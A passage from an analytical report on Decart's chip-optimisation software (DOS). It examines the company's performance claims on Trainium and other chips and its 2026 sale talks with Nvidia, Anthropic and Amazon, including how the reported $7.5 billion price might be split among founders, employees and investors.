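Splitting a model across chips lets each chip read only part of the parameters, but the chips then have to exchange results. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists Trainium3's memory bandwidth as 4.9 terabytes a second. At 8 bits per parameter, one chip would need 1.6 ms to read the model in the example, and eight chips sharing the job would need 0.2 ms. A model of this size typically has 32 layers, with two exchanges in each. Amazon puts the communication delay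 between Trainium3 chips at just under 10 microseconds, so the 64 exchanges would add about 0.64 ms. Eight chips would then take about 0.84 ms, which is less than twice as fast as one. To gain more speed, engineers have to run the exchanges at the same time as other work.

### Why tuned code does not move between chips

Most researchers write models in a general framework such as PyTorch, and a compiler translates the model into instructions for the chip. Code at that level moves fairly easily between chips, but kernels are harder to move because engineers fit each one to the memory and layout of a particular chip. An Nvidia H100 has 132 small processors with little memory of their own, so a kernel for it cuts a table into many small tiles. Trainium has a few large cores, each with a large memory beside it, and a kernel built around small tiles would leave much of that memory unused. The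 kernel would also need to be rewritten in another language, because programmers write Nvidia kernels in CUDA and Trainium kernels in Amazon's Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI). Google's TPU is closer to Trainium in layout but needs its own kernels and compiler.

Amazon's compiler can fuse and optimize a PyTorch model automatically, but according to *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp*, this prevents the programmer from making low-level improvements. Joe Rowell of Poolside, a company that trains its own AI models, described the usual compromise at an Amazon conference in December 2025. According to Kazuya's machine-made transcript in *Break through AI performance and cost barriers with AWS Trainium*, Rowell starts from PyTorch code that is perhaps 80% of the way there and gradually rewrites it in NKI.

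Tuning a model for a new chip can take months, and Decart says DOS reduces this to a few weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026). How much this saves depends on how much the customer spends on chips. For example, a company that rents 10,000 chips at $3 an hour spends about $22 million a month. If a different chip could do the same work for 30% less, the company would save $6.6 million a month. Switching three months earlier would therefore save about $20 million, far more than the pay of the engineers involved. A company with 50 chips would save about $100,000 over the same three months, which might not cover the cost of switching.

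Being able to switch chips also protects a buyer against shortages and price rises. Lee, Zhuo and Pang (2025) say this is why Apple can't rely on one hardware vendor. But Apple built its own system to run on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and the companies that would gain most from DOS are also the most able to build their own alternative.

### What Decart has published about DOS

Decart describes DOS as tuning the kernels, the compilers and the runtime, which manages the work while the model is running, to the hardware. It handles language, video and world models and fits into a customer's existing systems. In May 2026 Decart added "hardware-aware model design" to the list, in which its engineers shape the model itself to suit the chip. A customer with a finished model may not be able to use that part without retraining the model.

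Little else is public. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, notes that Decart hasn't shared detailed information on how DOS works, and that it is unclear whether its compilers replace the ones that chip makers supply. Decart has been freer with performance figures than with the comparisons behind them:

| Decart's claim | Chip | Compared with |
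|---|---|---|
| 30 times the frames per second | Trainium | an undefined "baseline" |
| 8 times the tokens per second | TPU | an undefined "baseline" |
| More than 100 times the cost efficiency | not stated | not stated |
| Over 1,600 tokens per second | not stated | an "industry average" of around 200 |
| Language models 14 times faster | Trainium and Nvidia Blackwell | about 70 tokens per second on another company's service |

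If the first claim refers to the 100 frames a second that Decart advertises elsewhere, the baseline was about three frames a second. That would be typical of code not yet tuned for the chip.

The language model figures are easier to judge, because other companies run the same models. Decart's product page gives 1,500 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Baseten's *How we made the fastest GPT-OSS on NVIDIA GPUs 60% faster* reports that the hosting company reached 650 tokens a second on Nvidia GPUs about ten weeks later, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis verified the result. Baseten used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer, reported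 3,000 tokens a second in August 2025, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (2025).

Decart's figure is therefore about 2.3 times that of a good GPU service from the year before and half that of Cerebras. This is a strong result, but far below eight times what a serious competitor could do. Decart's product page also claims responses "up to 3×" faster than leading systems, which is much more believable.

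The 14-times claim comes from Decart's *Overview* of Cogito, its hosted service for open language models. The baseline is a speed that the cloud company Together AI published for models of the Llama 70B class, which use all of their roughly 70 billion parameters for each token. Cogito's models include gpt-oss-120b, which uses only about 5 billion per token. By the arithmetic above, a model like gpt-oss-120b should run many times faster than a Llama 70B model on the same chip with the same software, so the comparison is weak evidence for DOS.

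The cost figures have a similar problem. Decart says DOS brings live video down to $0.01 a second, or $36 an hour, which is 144 times Leitersdorf's earlier figure of 25 cents an hour. The two figures may refer to different models, or one may be a price and the other a cost. Larger pictures can't explain the whole difference, since Lucy 2.0 produces only about 13 times as many pixels a second as the first Oasis.

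SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* are a fairer test because they compare chips at the same speed for each user, 50 tokens a second, so a chip can't rank higher by serving a huge batch too slowly for its users. Decart's own chart for an Nvidia GPU also plots speed per user against total output, the right way to show this trade-off, but it compares against an undefined "market average".

### Other suppliers, and AI that writes kernels

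Decart has called DOS "the only system capable of fully utilizing modern AI hardware". Many other companies are trying to do the same. Google gives TPU users ready-made kernels and tools for lower precision, according to Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX*. Together AI runs megakernels for a paying customer. Modular has a programming language, Mojo, for writing kernels that work on chips from several makers, and has published more than 750,000 lines of Mojo kernel code. Anthropic, a much larger Trainium user than Decart, does at least some of this work itself. One of its engineers demonstrated kernel tuning at the December conference, according to the transcript *AWS Trn3 UltraServers*.

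AI systems have also begun to write kernels. The task suits them because a program can check a new kernel's output against that of a slow but correct one, time both, and try again without human help. Autocomp does this for Trainium kernels written in NKI. AccelOpt, which Amazon (2026) lists among its conference papers, is a system of AI agents that optimizes kernels for accelerators and improves with experience. Modular has added coding skills to help AI agents write kernels in Mojo.

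This is a serious threat to DOS as a product. If an agent can move a customer's kernels to Trainium in days, few customers will pay much for a tool that does it in weeks. It is less of a threat to the engineers, who also decide how to design a model for a chip, what to keep in fast memory and how to divide the work, and who can use the same agents. The existing code will still lose value quickly unless the team keeps improving it, which fits Leitersdorf's remark in 2024 that technical advantages do not last.

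New chips can also make older techniques less useful. In August 2026 a speaker on the AI podcast Latent Space argued that the design of Nvidia's Rubin chips "kills" megakernels. Rubin has a feature called dependency triggers, which addresses one of the delays that had justified fusing kernels. According to the podcast's more cautious write-up, physical constraints remain. Fusion would still reduce reads and writes to main memory, so Rubin probably reduces the gain from megakernels without eliminating it.

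### Moving Lucy to Trainium

Until the summer of 2025, Decart ran its models entirely on Nvidia GPUs. Then an Amazon representative approached Leitersdorf at a conference, and Decart agreed to test Amazon's Trainium chip, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup that Amazon bought for $350 million in 2015, designs Amazon's AI chips, including Trainium.

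The tests went well enough for Amazon to invite Leitersdorf to appear at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud business, AWS. He had 26 days' notice. In early December 2025, as Amazon released Trainium3, he showed Lucy transforming his own image live on stage, with 16 backup systems ready.

His brother Orian, the chief scientist, explained the engineering at the same conference. Lucy has to run its whole network several times for each frame, and on GPUs the repeated trips to main memory had made this slow. On Trainium, Decart's engineers kept the intermediate results in the large memory beside each core. Trainium also has separate units for communication, so the chips could exchange data while the main units kept calculating. The engineers wrote the code in NKI and used Amazon's profiler, which records what each part of the chip is doing, to find the remaining idle time.

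These are the standard methods, fusion and overlap, applied to a chip whose layout suits them. Orian Leitersdorf said the result was 80% utilization. In May 2026 Nafea Bshara, the Annapurna vice president, said that Lucy 2 exceeded 80% on Trainium3. A utilization of 80% is about double Lambda's norm, but that norm is for training language models on GPUs, and the transcript doesn't make clear whether Orian meant training or inference. Bshara's statement is useful support because Annapurna could measure the figure itself, though it also wanted to sell the chip.

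### How much faster was it?

Amazon said in December 2025 that Decart was achieving "4x faster frame generation at half the cost of GPUs". Leitersdorf gave Calcalist the numbers behind the speed claim, at most 26 frames a second on a GPU and "approaching" 101 on Trainium. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) reports that AWS's customer page gives a fall in processing time from 40 ms to 10 ms, which is a rise from 25 to 100 frames a second if the system makes one frame at a time. These three claims probably describe the same result and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

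It is also uncertain whether Decart had fully reached that speed. TechBriefly's *Decart partners with AWS to boost real-time video AI capabilities* (2025), published the same week, gives up to 40 frames a second on Trainium2 and describes 100 on Trainium3 as the goal. Orian Leitersdorf said Trainium3 was twice as fast as Trainium2, which was twice as fast as "state-of-the-art GPUs". That would make Trainium3 four times as fast as those GPUs, but 40 frames a second is only about one and a half times as fast as 26.

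None of these accounts names the GPU. GeekRadar adds that Decart also left out details of resolution, batching and picture quality needed to repeat the test. Trainium3 is rated about 1.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic and has about 1.5 times the memory bandwidth. If the GPU was an H100, most of a fourfold gain must have come from better use of the chip, changes to the model or a larger number of chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are rated higher than Trainium3 on both measures, so a fourfold lead over those would be more surprising. However, Decart had spent two years tuning its code for Nvidia, so its GPU version was probably hard to beat.

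Amazon also doesn't specify whether "half the cost" means per hour or per frame. If the Trainium system costs half as much per hour and makes four times as many frames, each frame costs an eighth as much. If each frame costs half as much, the system costs twice as much per hour.

Yotta Labs' *Difflet* (2026) is a useful comparison because it specifies its baseline, an H100. Yotta, another software supplier, ran six image and video models on Trainium and reported up to 4.10 times the H100's output per dollar. Trainium matched or beat the H100's speed on most of the models, so much of that advantage seems to come from Amazon's lower price. This is also a vendor's own test, but it shows that Decart wasn't the only company able to run video models well on Trainium.

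The service Decart sold ran at 30 frames a second, not 100, when Lucy 2.0 launched in January 2026. The Cogito documentation gives a latency below 50 ms for that model on Trainium. Ordinary cameras often supply only 30 frames a second, so the practical value of the extra speed for Decart may have been that it could serve three viewers where GPUs could barely serve one.

Leitersdorf also credited Trainium with reducing drift. TechBriefly quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that Decart could previously run a model for only 1.5 to 2 seconds before the picture turned to noise, and that Trainium allowed a bigger and more stable model. This seems to conflict with Decart's promise in July 2025 of "infinite" video from Mirage on Nvidia chips. The quotation has a gap in the middle, so he may have been talking about an earlier breakthrough in the first half and Trainium in the second.

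### Amazon as supplier and customer

In December 2025 Decart began offering Lucy through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that lets companies use AI models without running the models themselves. Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart had become one of Amazon's largest AI chip customers after Anthropic. If so, it was still a much smaller customer than Anthropic. Amazon had connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips in a cluster for Anthropic, while Decart said in August that it had spent less than $10 million of its investors' money.

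By May 2026 the two companies had a commercial agreement and a joint sales effort, and Decart was calling Amazon a "strategic customer". Decart was also Amazon's customer, since it used Amazon's chips. In its announcement, Decart didn't disclose how much Amazon paid or exactly what it bought. Lucy also gave AWS a demonstration that a demanding model could run better on Trainium than on Nvidia's chips. According to Calcalist, the strongest advantage of Nvidia's chips was the CUDA software around them.

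### The round of May 2026

On 18 May 2026 Decart announced that it had raised $300 million and released DOS 2.0, the version with a speed of 1,600 tokens a second. Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that specializes in AI, led the round. Nvidia invested for the first time, as did Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and the venture arms of Adobe, Toyota and eBay. Sequoia, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures invested again. The individual backers included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Michael Eisner, the former head of Disney.

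Decart didn't state a valuation. SiliconANGLE reported "nearly $4 billion", and Globes' *Decart raises $300m including Nvidia investment* attributes the $4 billion figure to the Wall Street Journal. The parties had not confirmed the figure, according to ActuIA's *Why Nvidia is Betting on Decart*.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead or named investors | Valuation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
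| Pre-seed | not announced (made September 2023) | undisclosed | Zeev Ventures | undisclosed | – |
| Seed | October 2024 | $21 million | Sequoia (lead) | $100 million | $21 million |
| Series A | December 2024 | $32 million | Benchmark (lead) | about $500 million (estimate) | $53 million |
| Series B | August 2025 | $100 million | Sequoia, Benchmark, Zeev Ventures, Aleph | $3.1 billion | $153 million |
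| 2026 round | May 2026 | $300 million | Radical Ventures (lead) | nearly $4 billion (reported) | $453 million |

The sum matches Decart's total of "over $450 million". In December 2025 Calcalist put the total at $156 million, $3 million more than the rounds announced by then. The difference could be the pre-seed money, though Calcalist doesn't explain it.

The $4 billion valuation was 29% higher than nine months earlier, after a sixfold rise in the eight months before that. If the figure includes the new cash, as is usual, investors valued the existing business at $3.7 billion, only 19% more than in August. They were still paying a high price for a company with undisclosed revenue, but their expectations were growing much more slowly.

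Nvidia invested in Decart even though DOS makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia. ActuIA explains that the investment gave Nvidia a position in software that also serves its rivals. The stake would also pay off if Decart did well on any chip, and Decart remained a customer for Nvidia's hardware. ActuIA's summary wrongly describes the entire $300 million as Nvidia's investment. Radical led the round, and Nvidia's share is undisclosed.

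Decart said in the announcement that it was earning "significant revenue" by licensing DOS to cloud providers, AI laboratories and the largest data centre operators. It gave no figure and named only one of these customers, Amazon. It named no buyers for Lucy. Even if Decart had annual revenue of $100 million, far more than it had claimed, the reported valuation would have been 40 times that amount.

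The announcement didn't include a headcount either. Decart had 60 employees in August 2025 and later added a New York office to those in Tel Aviv and San Francisco, according to Contrary Research.

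## The talks with Nvidia, Anthropic and Amazon, August to November 2026

In July 2026, two months after the funding round, Dean Leitersdorf said on stage in Paris that he couldn't imagine being in any other market. On 10 August the Israeli business dailies Calcalist and Globes reported that Decart was in talks to sell itself.

Almost everything known about the next fifteen weeks comes from unnamed sources. Decart, Nvidia, Anthropic and Amazon declined to comment or didn't reply to reporters. Amazon was the first of them to confirm anything, on 23 November.

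### Nvidia first, then Anthropic

Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) put the offers at about $5 billion, up from a valuation of nearly $4 billion in May, and said that one of them was believed to come from Nvidia. It didn't say whose estimate this was. It also cited "market sources" who knew Decart and questioned whether anyone meant to buy it, because its sales were low and it had changed its product focus. They thought a buyer would be more interested in its engineers than in its products.

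On 13 August Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was in talks to buy Decart for about $6 billion (Doan, Gould and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion*). One of them said that Decart's team would join the part of Anthropic that works on inference and performance. Anthropic was attracted by Decart's chip software, which could let it serve more customers with the chips it already had. Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* (2026) gave a similar reason, stressing that the software worked on several makers' chips.

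Soon afterwards, Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal* reported that Anthropic and Decart were exchanging advanced drafts and could sign in September. It said Decart had first chosen to negotiate with Nvidia, then halted those talks when Anthropic made its offer. The $7 billion price is doubtful because the article describes it as roughly 50% above the $4 billion valuation, which would be about $6 billion, the figure Bloomberg and Globes gave.

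### Why the owners preferred the lower offer

Nvidia had offered more than Anthropic. Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026), published on 16 August, estimated Nvidia's offer at $7–8 billion and said that Anthropic would pay no more than $6 billion. Anthropic would pay only a few hundred million dollars of that in cash and the rest in its own shares.

Anthropic was still private and was preparing to list on the stock market. According to Calcalist, recent private deals had valued it at about $1 trillion, and investors were discussing $2 trillion for the listing. Its second-quarter revenue had reportedly risen from $787 million to $11.5 billion in a year. If Decart's owners received $6 billion in shares priced at the lower valuation and Anthropic then traded at the higher one, those shares would be worth $12 billion. No report gives the share price the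 two sides used. A much smaller gain, of 17% to 33%, would have been enough to match Nvidia's estimated offer if the whole $6 billion were in shares.

The owners would also have taken on the risk that the share price would fall. They couldn't easily sell the shares before the listing, and existing shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing to sell. Racheli Guz-Lavi, a tax lawyer, told Globes that Israel taxes people who receive shares as payment even if they can't yet sell them, but that they can postpone the tax under certain conditions. Without a postponement, the founders could have had to pay tax of up to 35% of their gain in cash while holding mostly shares.

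Money may not have been the only reason. Calcalist reported that the founders and Sequoia, the largest outside investor, thought Anthropic was the best company to develop Decart further. Anthropic had no development centre in Israel, so Decart would have become its first. That would have suited Leitersdorf, who had said he wanted to put Israel on the map in AI. The founders' preference mattered a lot because, by industry estimates, they still held about 64% of the shares.

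### Why Anthropic withdrew

On 8 September Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed people, that Anthropic had decided against the purchase. Anthropic had already carried out due diligence, a buyer's inspection of a company's technology, contracts and accounts. One person said the companies might still work together, and Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) gives the examples of Anthropic becoming a customer or an investor. According to Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026), the two sides had signed only a letter of intent, so Anthropic could leave without paying a penalty.

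Neither company has explained the decision publicly. Only one of the published explanations comes from people said to be close to the talks, whom Globes called "sources close to Decart". They said Anthropic was enthusiastic about the technology but insisted on moving the centre of operations to San Francisco. Anthropic planned for the roughly 100 employees in Israel to move to California under personal agreements. The founders wanted to stay in Tel Aviv and refused.

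This conflicts with what Globes had reported three weeks earlier, when it expected Decart to remain a research centre, with 89 employees in Israel and 17 in the United States. Anthropic may have raised the demand late, or the people who spoke to Globes in August may have assumed that the team would stay. The relocation story also suited Decart, because a company that needs another buyer would rather be known for refusing to move than for failing an inspection. Gilad (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *They Chose Anthropic* that people in the industry also mentioned the relocation demand, but they could have heard about it from the same sources.

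A second explanation is that the software disappointed Anthropic. According to Globes, Bloomberg speculated that this had happened, or that the software was good but Anthropic decided it could build something similar or buy it more cheaply elsewhere. Calcalist's *What made Anthropic walk away from the $6 billion Decart deal?* asked whether the gains had shrunk at very large scale. None of these accounts cites anyone who saw the test results. Anthropic's engineers already tuned their own code for Trainium, which gives some indirect support to the idea that the company could do the work itself. Amazon's later purchase suggests that the software had no serious fault on Trainium, which Amazon was in a good position to check. It is weaker evidence about how well the software ran on Google's chips or on clusters of Anthropic's size.

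The timing of the listing is another possible reason. A company about to sell shares to the public has to describe any large purchase to investors, and Calcalist suggested in August that the Decart deal was already delaying Anthropic's prospectus. In September it pointed out that SpaceX completed its listing before buying the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion. This explanation is plausible, but Globes presents it as market speculation. Anthropic also knew about its listing plans when the talks began, so those plans don't explain what changed between August and September.

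Calcalist thought a financial surprise was unlikely in such a young company, with annual revenue of "several tens of millions of dollars". That figure is more specific than any Decart had given, but Calcalist doesn't name a source. If it means $50 million, Anthropic would have been paying 120 times annual revenue, and would have known that long before due diligence ended. Calcalist also wondered whether Leitersdorf would stay committed after a sale and whether Qatar's investment in Anthropic had played a part, but offered no evidence for either.

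### Amazon and the other reported bidders

Calcalist predicted that few buyers would want a company that Anthropic had examined closely and turned down. According to ynet's Hebrew article *The Deal Is Signed* (Hazani and Shulman, 2026), Decart went back to Nvidia, but Nvidia refused to reopen the talks. Nvidia had just announced that it was buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion. Hazani and Shulman write that Amazon was the next candidate and responded favourably, which suggests that Decart approached Amazon.

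The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL*, a summary of Israeli press reports, says the negotiations took about two months, which would mean they began in late September, roughly two weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal became public. The Wall Street Journal reported the talks on 11 October, citing people familiar with them, and put the price at around $7 billion. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026).

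On 19 November, Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026), again citing unnamed sources, named Nafea Bshara as the executive leading the purchase for Amazon. Bshara co-founded Annapurna Labs and had publicly vouched for Decart's results on Trainium in May. He therefore knew the software from his own unit's work with it, whereas Anthropic had to judge it in a few weeks of due diligence. Globes expected Amazon to announce the deal at its re:Invent conference on 30 November, but the parties signed on the night of Sunday 22 November, according to Hazani and Shulman, and Amazon announced the agreement the next day.

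Reports named three other companies, but none described an actual offer from them:

- **SpaceX.** Calcalist reported that Elon Musk's company had held talks with Decart. Musk called the report "fake news" on X.
- **Google.** In August Calcalist named Google as a company that might examine a purchase, which is well short of reporting a bid.
- **Nebius.** DoNews' *Anthropic尽调后放弃，亚马逊为何还在追Decart？*, a column on a Chinese technology site, says the media had listed this cloud computing company among the potential buyers. It doesn't say which media.

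### The two offers compared

Gilad (2026) compared the two deals in Globes' Hebrew article *Amazon or Anthropic* on the day of Amazon's announcement. He judged that the gap had narrowed but that the deals still differed significantly in payment timing and employee conditions. The table combines the terms that Globes, Bloomberg and ynet reported. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published its terms.

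| | Anthropic (August) | Amazon (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about $6 billion | about $7.5 billion |
| Form of payment | mostly Anthropic shares, with a few hundred million dollars in cash | cash and Amazon shares, in a split not reported |
| Timing | shares hard to sell until Anthropic listed | several payments, with some of the money tied to targets over five years |
| Conditions on staff | a move to California, according to sources close to Decart | the three founders stay for five years |
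| What the buyer wanted | the whole company | the chip software and the team, without the AI models |

Amazon's price is $1.5 billion higher, but part of it comes later and depends on results. If Amazon paid half at closing and the rest in five equal yearly instalments, and money a year from now were worth 10% less than money today, the $7.5 billion would be worth about $6.5 billion at closing, before any allowance for missed targets. The real split may be quite different, but any delay narrows the gap between the two offers.

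The value of Anthropic's offer depended on its share price after a stock market listing that had not yet happened. If Anthropic listed at a valuation of $2 trillion, its offer could have been worth far more than Amazon's, but after a poor listing it could have been worth less. The listing date was also uncertain. In August Calcalist expected it in September or October, but by mid-October Anthropic was aiming for some time before Thanksgiving, according to The Straits Times. Amazon's shares are already publicly traded, so Decart's owners can value them exactly and sell them once the terms allow it.

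If the relocation story is true, Amazon was the easier buyer for the staff. Annapurna already had engineers in Israel, so Amazon had less reason to move a team out of Tel Aviv. But the founders have to stay with Amazon for five years, a long commitment given that they built and sold Decart in just over three. The reports on Anthropic's offer don't mention a fixed period.

### From $5 billion to $7.5 billion

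The reported price rose by half in fifteen weeks, but the best-supported explanation is that the highest offer hardly rose. Six days after reporting offers of about $5 billion, Globes put Nvidia's offer at $7–8 billion, and Amazon's price is in the middle of that range. Calcalist separately reported that Nvidia had offered more than Anthropic. Nvidia may have raised its bid in those six days, or the first estimate may have been too low. These reports are only press estimates, but they date from August, before anyone had a reason to justify Amazon's price.

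The payment terms probably explain some of the difference too. A buyer can agree to a higher total if it pays part of it later and only when the sellers meet targets. More than one outlet has reported such conditions, but none says how much of the $7.5 billion depends on them. The total is also uncertain. Globes reports "more than" $7.5 billion, while The Yeshiva World reports "up to" $7.5 billion, which would mean the sellers could receive less.

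Amazon also had more to gain than most buyers, because better software makes every Trainium chip more useful to its customers, and it had more than a year of experience with Decart's software. That is a good reason to pay a high price, but nobody has published Amazon's calculation. In October, Gilad (2026) argued in the Hebrew commentary *The Giant Deal That Made Amazon Speed Up Its Talks* that a large deal between Nvidia and AMD, another chip maker, had made Amazon move faster. His commentary is the only source for that claim.

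A bidding war is a less likely explanation. In August Decart had at least two interested buyers, but by late September Anthropic had withdrawn and Nvidia had refused to return. No report names a company bidding against Amazon that autumn, so Decart should have been in a weaker position than before. It may have had another offer that never became public, or persuaded Amazon that a rival could still appear. There is also no published sign that Decart's business grew by close to half during those weeks.

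## The agreement of 23 November 2026: what Amazon buys and who is paid

Amazon announced that it was buying the proprietary technology behind DOS and hiring Decart's founders, researchers and engineers. It gave no completion date, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 notes in *アマゾン、AI新興Decartの最適化技術を買い取りへ* (2026).

Deutscher's phrase "key assets" describes the deal more accurately than the many headlines saying that Amazon is buying Decart. If Bloomberg's source is right that the deal excludes the AI models, Lucy and Oasis will stay with Decart.

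Amazon and Decart have signed a binding agreement but have not closed the deal. Ownership and money change hands only at closing, after the remaining conditions are met. Anadolu Ajansı reports that Amazon called these conditions customary and said they included regulatory approval. *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the deal was still waiting for clearance on 30 November, and neither company had announced a clearance or a closing by early December. Merger law in the United States and Israel covers large purchases of assets as well as shares, so buying only part of Decart doesn't by itself exempt Amazon from review.

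### Buying assets instead of shares

In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders and takes over the whole company, including its debts, lawsuits and unwanted products. In an asset purchase, the buyer pays the company itself and gets only what the contract lists, while the company keeps everything else.

Employees aren't property, so Amazon has to offer each Decart employee a new job, which they can refuse. The payment for the software goes to Decart first, and shareholders get their part only when Decart pays a dividend, buys back their shares or winds itself up. But money that Amazon promises the founders for staying can go to them directly.

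In a similar deal in 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Covariant, a robotics startup, and licensed its models. DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* describes that deal and compares it to Amazon's earlier "not-quite acquisition" of the AI company Adept. A licence lets the buyer use technology that someone else still owns. Amazon is instead buying Decart's software outright, so Decart could keep licensing it to cloud providers and AI laboratories only if the contract allowed that.

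The contract isn't public, and the exact legal form may be more complicated. Shortly before the signing, Calcalist reported that changes to the deal's legal structure had delayed the talks (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart*).

### The price and how Amazon pays it

The Financial Times and The Information both reported a figure of about $7.5 billion on 21 November, two days before Bloomberg did. All three may have relied on the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

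The reports differ on how Amazon will pay. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) says the deal is "structured in shares" and depends on meeting targets over five years. Hazani and Shulman of Calcalist say Amazon will pay in cash and shares, in several payments.

Amazon is more likely to be paying in both cash and shares. Calcalist had already reported this before the signing, and Globes itself calculates the founders' tax on the assumption that they receive only cash. Both papers could also be partly right. Amazon may be paying Decart's investors mainly in cash at closing and the founders mainly in shares later, which would make sense because only the founders' future work matters to Amazon, but no report describes such a split.

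It is also unclear how much of the price depends on targets. According to Faisal, Calcalist reported before the signing that Amazon would pay more than $7 billion in cash, stock and deferred payments, plus "earnouts" that could bring the total to nearly $7.5 billion. An earnout is a payment the buyer owes only if the business reaches an agreed result after the sale. On those figures, less than $500 million, or under 7% of the price, depends on performance, but Globes' wording suggests that much more does.

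None of these reports specifies the targets. A target based on DOS revenue would be hard to apply once Amazon has built the software into its own products, because customers would no longer pay for it separately. A technical target, such as the speed of a given model on Trainium, would be easier to measure, but Amazon would still control the team's budget and priorities, which would affect the team's chances of meeting it.

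### The five-year condition

The three founders have committed to staying at Amazon for five years. They will receive the full amount only if they stay, and most of their money comes in the later years, according to Globes. This retention condition protects Amazon, which is paying for people as much as for code. If the founders left after six months, Amazon would still own DOS but would have lost the people best able to adapt it to the next chip.

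Suppose a founder is due $1.6 billion and, using invented percentages, receives 20% at closing and then 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% at the end of each of the five years. If he left after three years, he would have collected $800 million and would give up the other half. Any schedule weighted towards the end keeps the incentive to stay strong until the final payment.

Globes calls five years exceptionally long and notes that serial entrepreneurs usually leave when their commitment ends. The condition can keep the founders employed but can't ensure that they work as hard as they did at their own company. It also doesn't settle what happens if Amazon dismisses one of them, though contracts of this kind usually pay out in full if the dismissal is without good cause.

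According to Calcalist, the founders also promised not to start a competing business. Courts in Israel and California are reluctant to enforce such promises against ordinary employees, but less so against people who have sold a business. The promise matters because DOS depends heavily on knowledge the founders could take with them.

The condition affects how Amazon accounts for the deal. Under US accounting rules, money that a seller would lose by leaving counts as pay for work after the sale, and the buyer records it as a staff cost over the period the seller must stay. Any purchase price Amazon publishes for Decart's technology could therefore be well below $7.5 billion even if the press reports are correct.

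### Who receives the money

Globes estimates that the three founders together hold about 64% of Decart's shares. At a price of $7.5 billion, those shares are worth $4.8 billion, an average of $1.6 billion each, though the paper gives the average as $1.5 billion. The brothers and Shalev may well hold different amounts. Orian Leitersdorf was discharged from the army only this year, according to a Hebrew article by Gilad on who gains from the deal.

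Gilad (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *Amazon Buys Decart and About 100 Employees Are on Their Way to Becoming Millionaires* that about 100 employees will share roughly $450 million. That is 6% of the price and an average of $4.5 million each. Individual amounts probably vary widely, because early employees usually receive more shares than later ones. The employees include Yossi Sariel, the former commander of Unit 8200.

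The remaining 30%, or $2.25 billion, would go to the investors. They had put in about $453 million in the announced rounds, so as a group they would get back about five times their money.

Investors' returns would differ sharply between rounds. The table estimates each round's holding from the reported valuations, assuming that each valuation included the new money, that all the money went into new shares and that later rounds reduced all existing holdings in the same proportion.

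| Round | Paid in | Estimated holding at the sale | Value at $7.5 billion | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2024 | $21 million | 17.6% | $1.32 billion | 63 |
| Series A, 2024 | $32 million | 5.7% | $430 million | 13 |
| Series B, 2025 | $100 million | 3.0% | $224 million | 2.2 |
| May 2026 | $300 million | 7.5% | $563 million | 1.9 |
| Total | $453 million | 33.8% | $2.54 billion | 5.6 |

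Investors who bought in May 2026 would nearly double their money in about half a year if Amazon paid them promptly. More than half of all investors' proceeds would go to those who bought in the seed round, when Decart had 25 employees and no public product.

The investors' estimated holdings add up to about 34%, but Globes' figures leave only 30% for them. Counting the smaller investment that Zeev Ventures made before the seed round would widen the gap. The founders may therefore hold somewhat less than 64%. If investors have 34% and employees 6%, the founders have 60%, worth $4.5 billion. That would fit Globes' average of $1.5 billion per founder, though this could be a coincidence, since the Series A valuation was only an estimate.

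### Why the real split may differ

All these sums are calculated as if $7.5 billion were the price of Decart's shares, divided among the owners in proportion to their holdings. The actual payments may be divided differently.

Part of the $7.5 billion may be retention money for the founders alone. If that part were $1.5 billion, all the owners would divide the remaining $6 billion, and the investors' 30% would be worth $1.8 billion instead of $2.25 billion. The founders would receive $3.84 billion for their shares and $1.5 billion for staying, together 71% of the $7.5 billion. The investors therefore had a reason to resist a large retention payment, and Amazon had a reason to want one.

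Venture investors also usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. In the most common version, an investor chooses between getting its money back and taking a proportional share of the proceeds. At $7.5 billion, investors in every round would receive more by taking the proportional share, so the preference wouldn't affect the payouts. In a rarer version, called participating preferred, investors get both. If all of Decart's investors had participating preferred shares, they would first receive $453 million and then 30% of the remaining $7.05 billion, for a total of $2.57 billion. The founders would receive about $290 million less than in Globes' calculation. Decart hasn't published the terms of its preferred shares.

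Because the deal is an asset sale, Decart keeps its models and whatever remains of the $300 million it raised in May. Its shareholders still own those through the company, so their total gain could be larger than their share of Amazon's payment.

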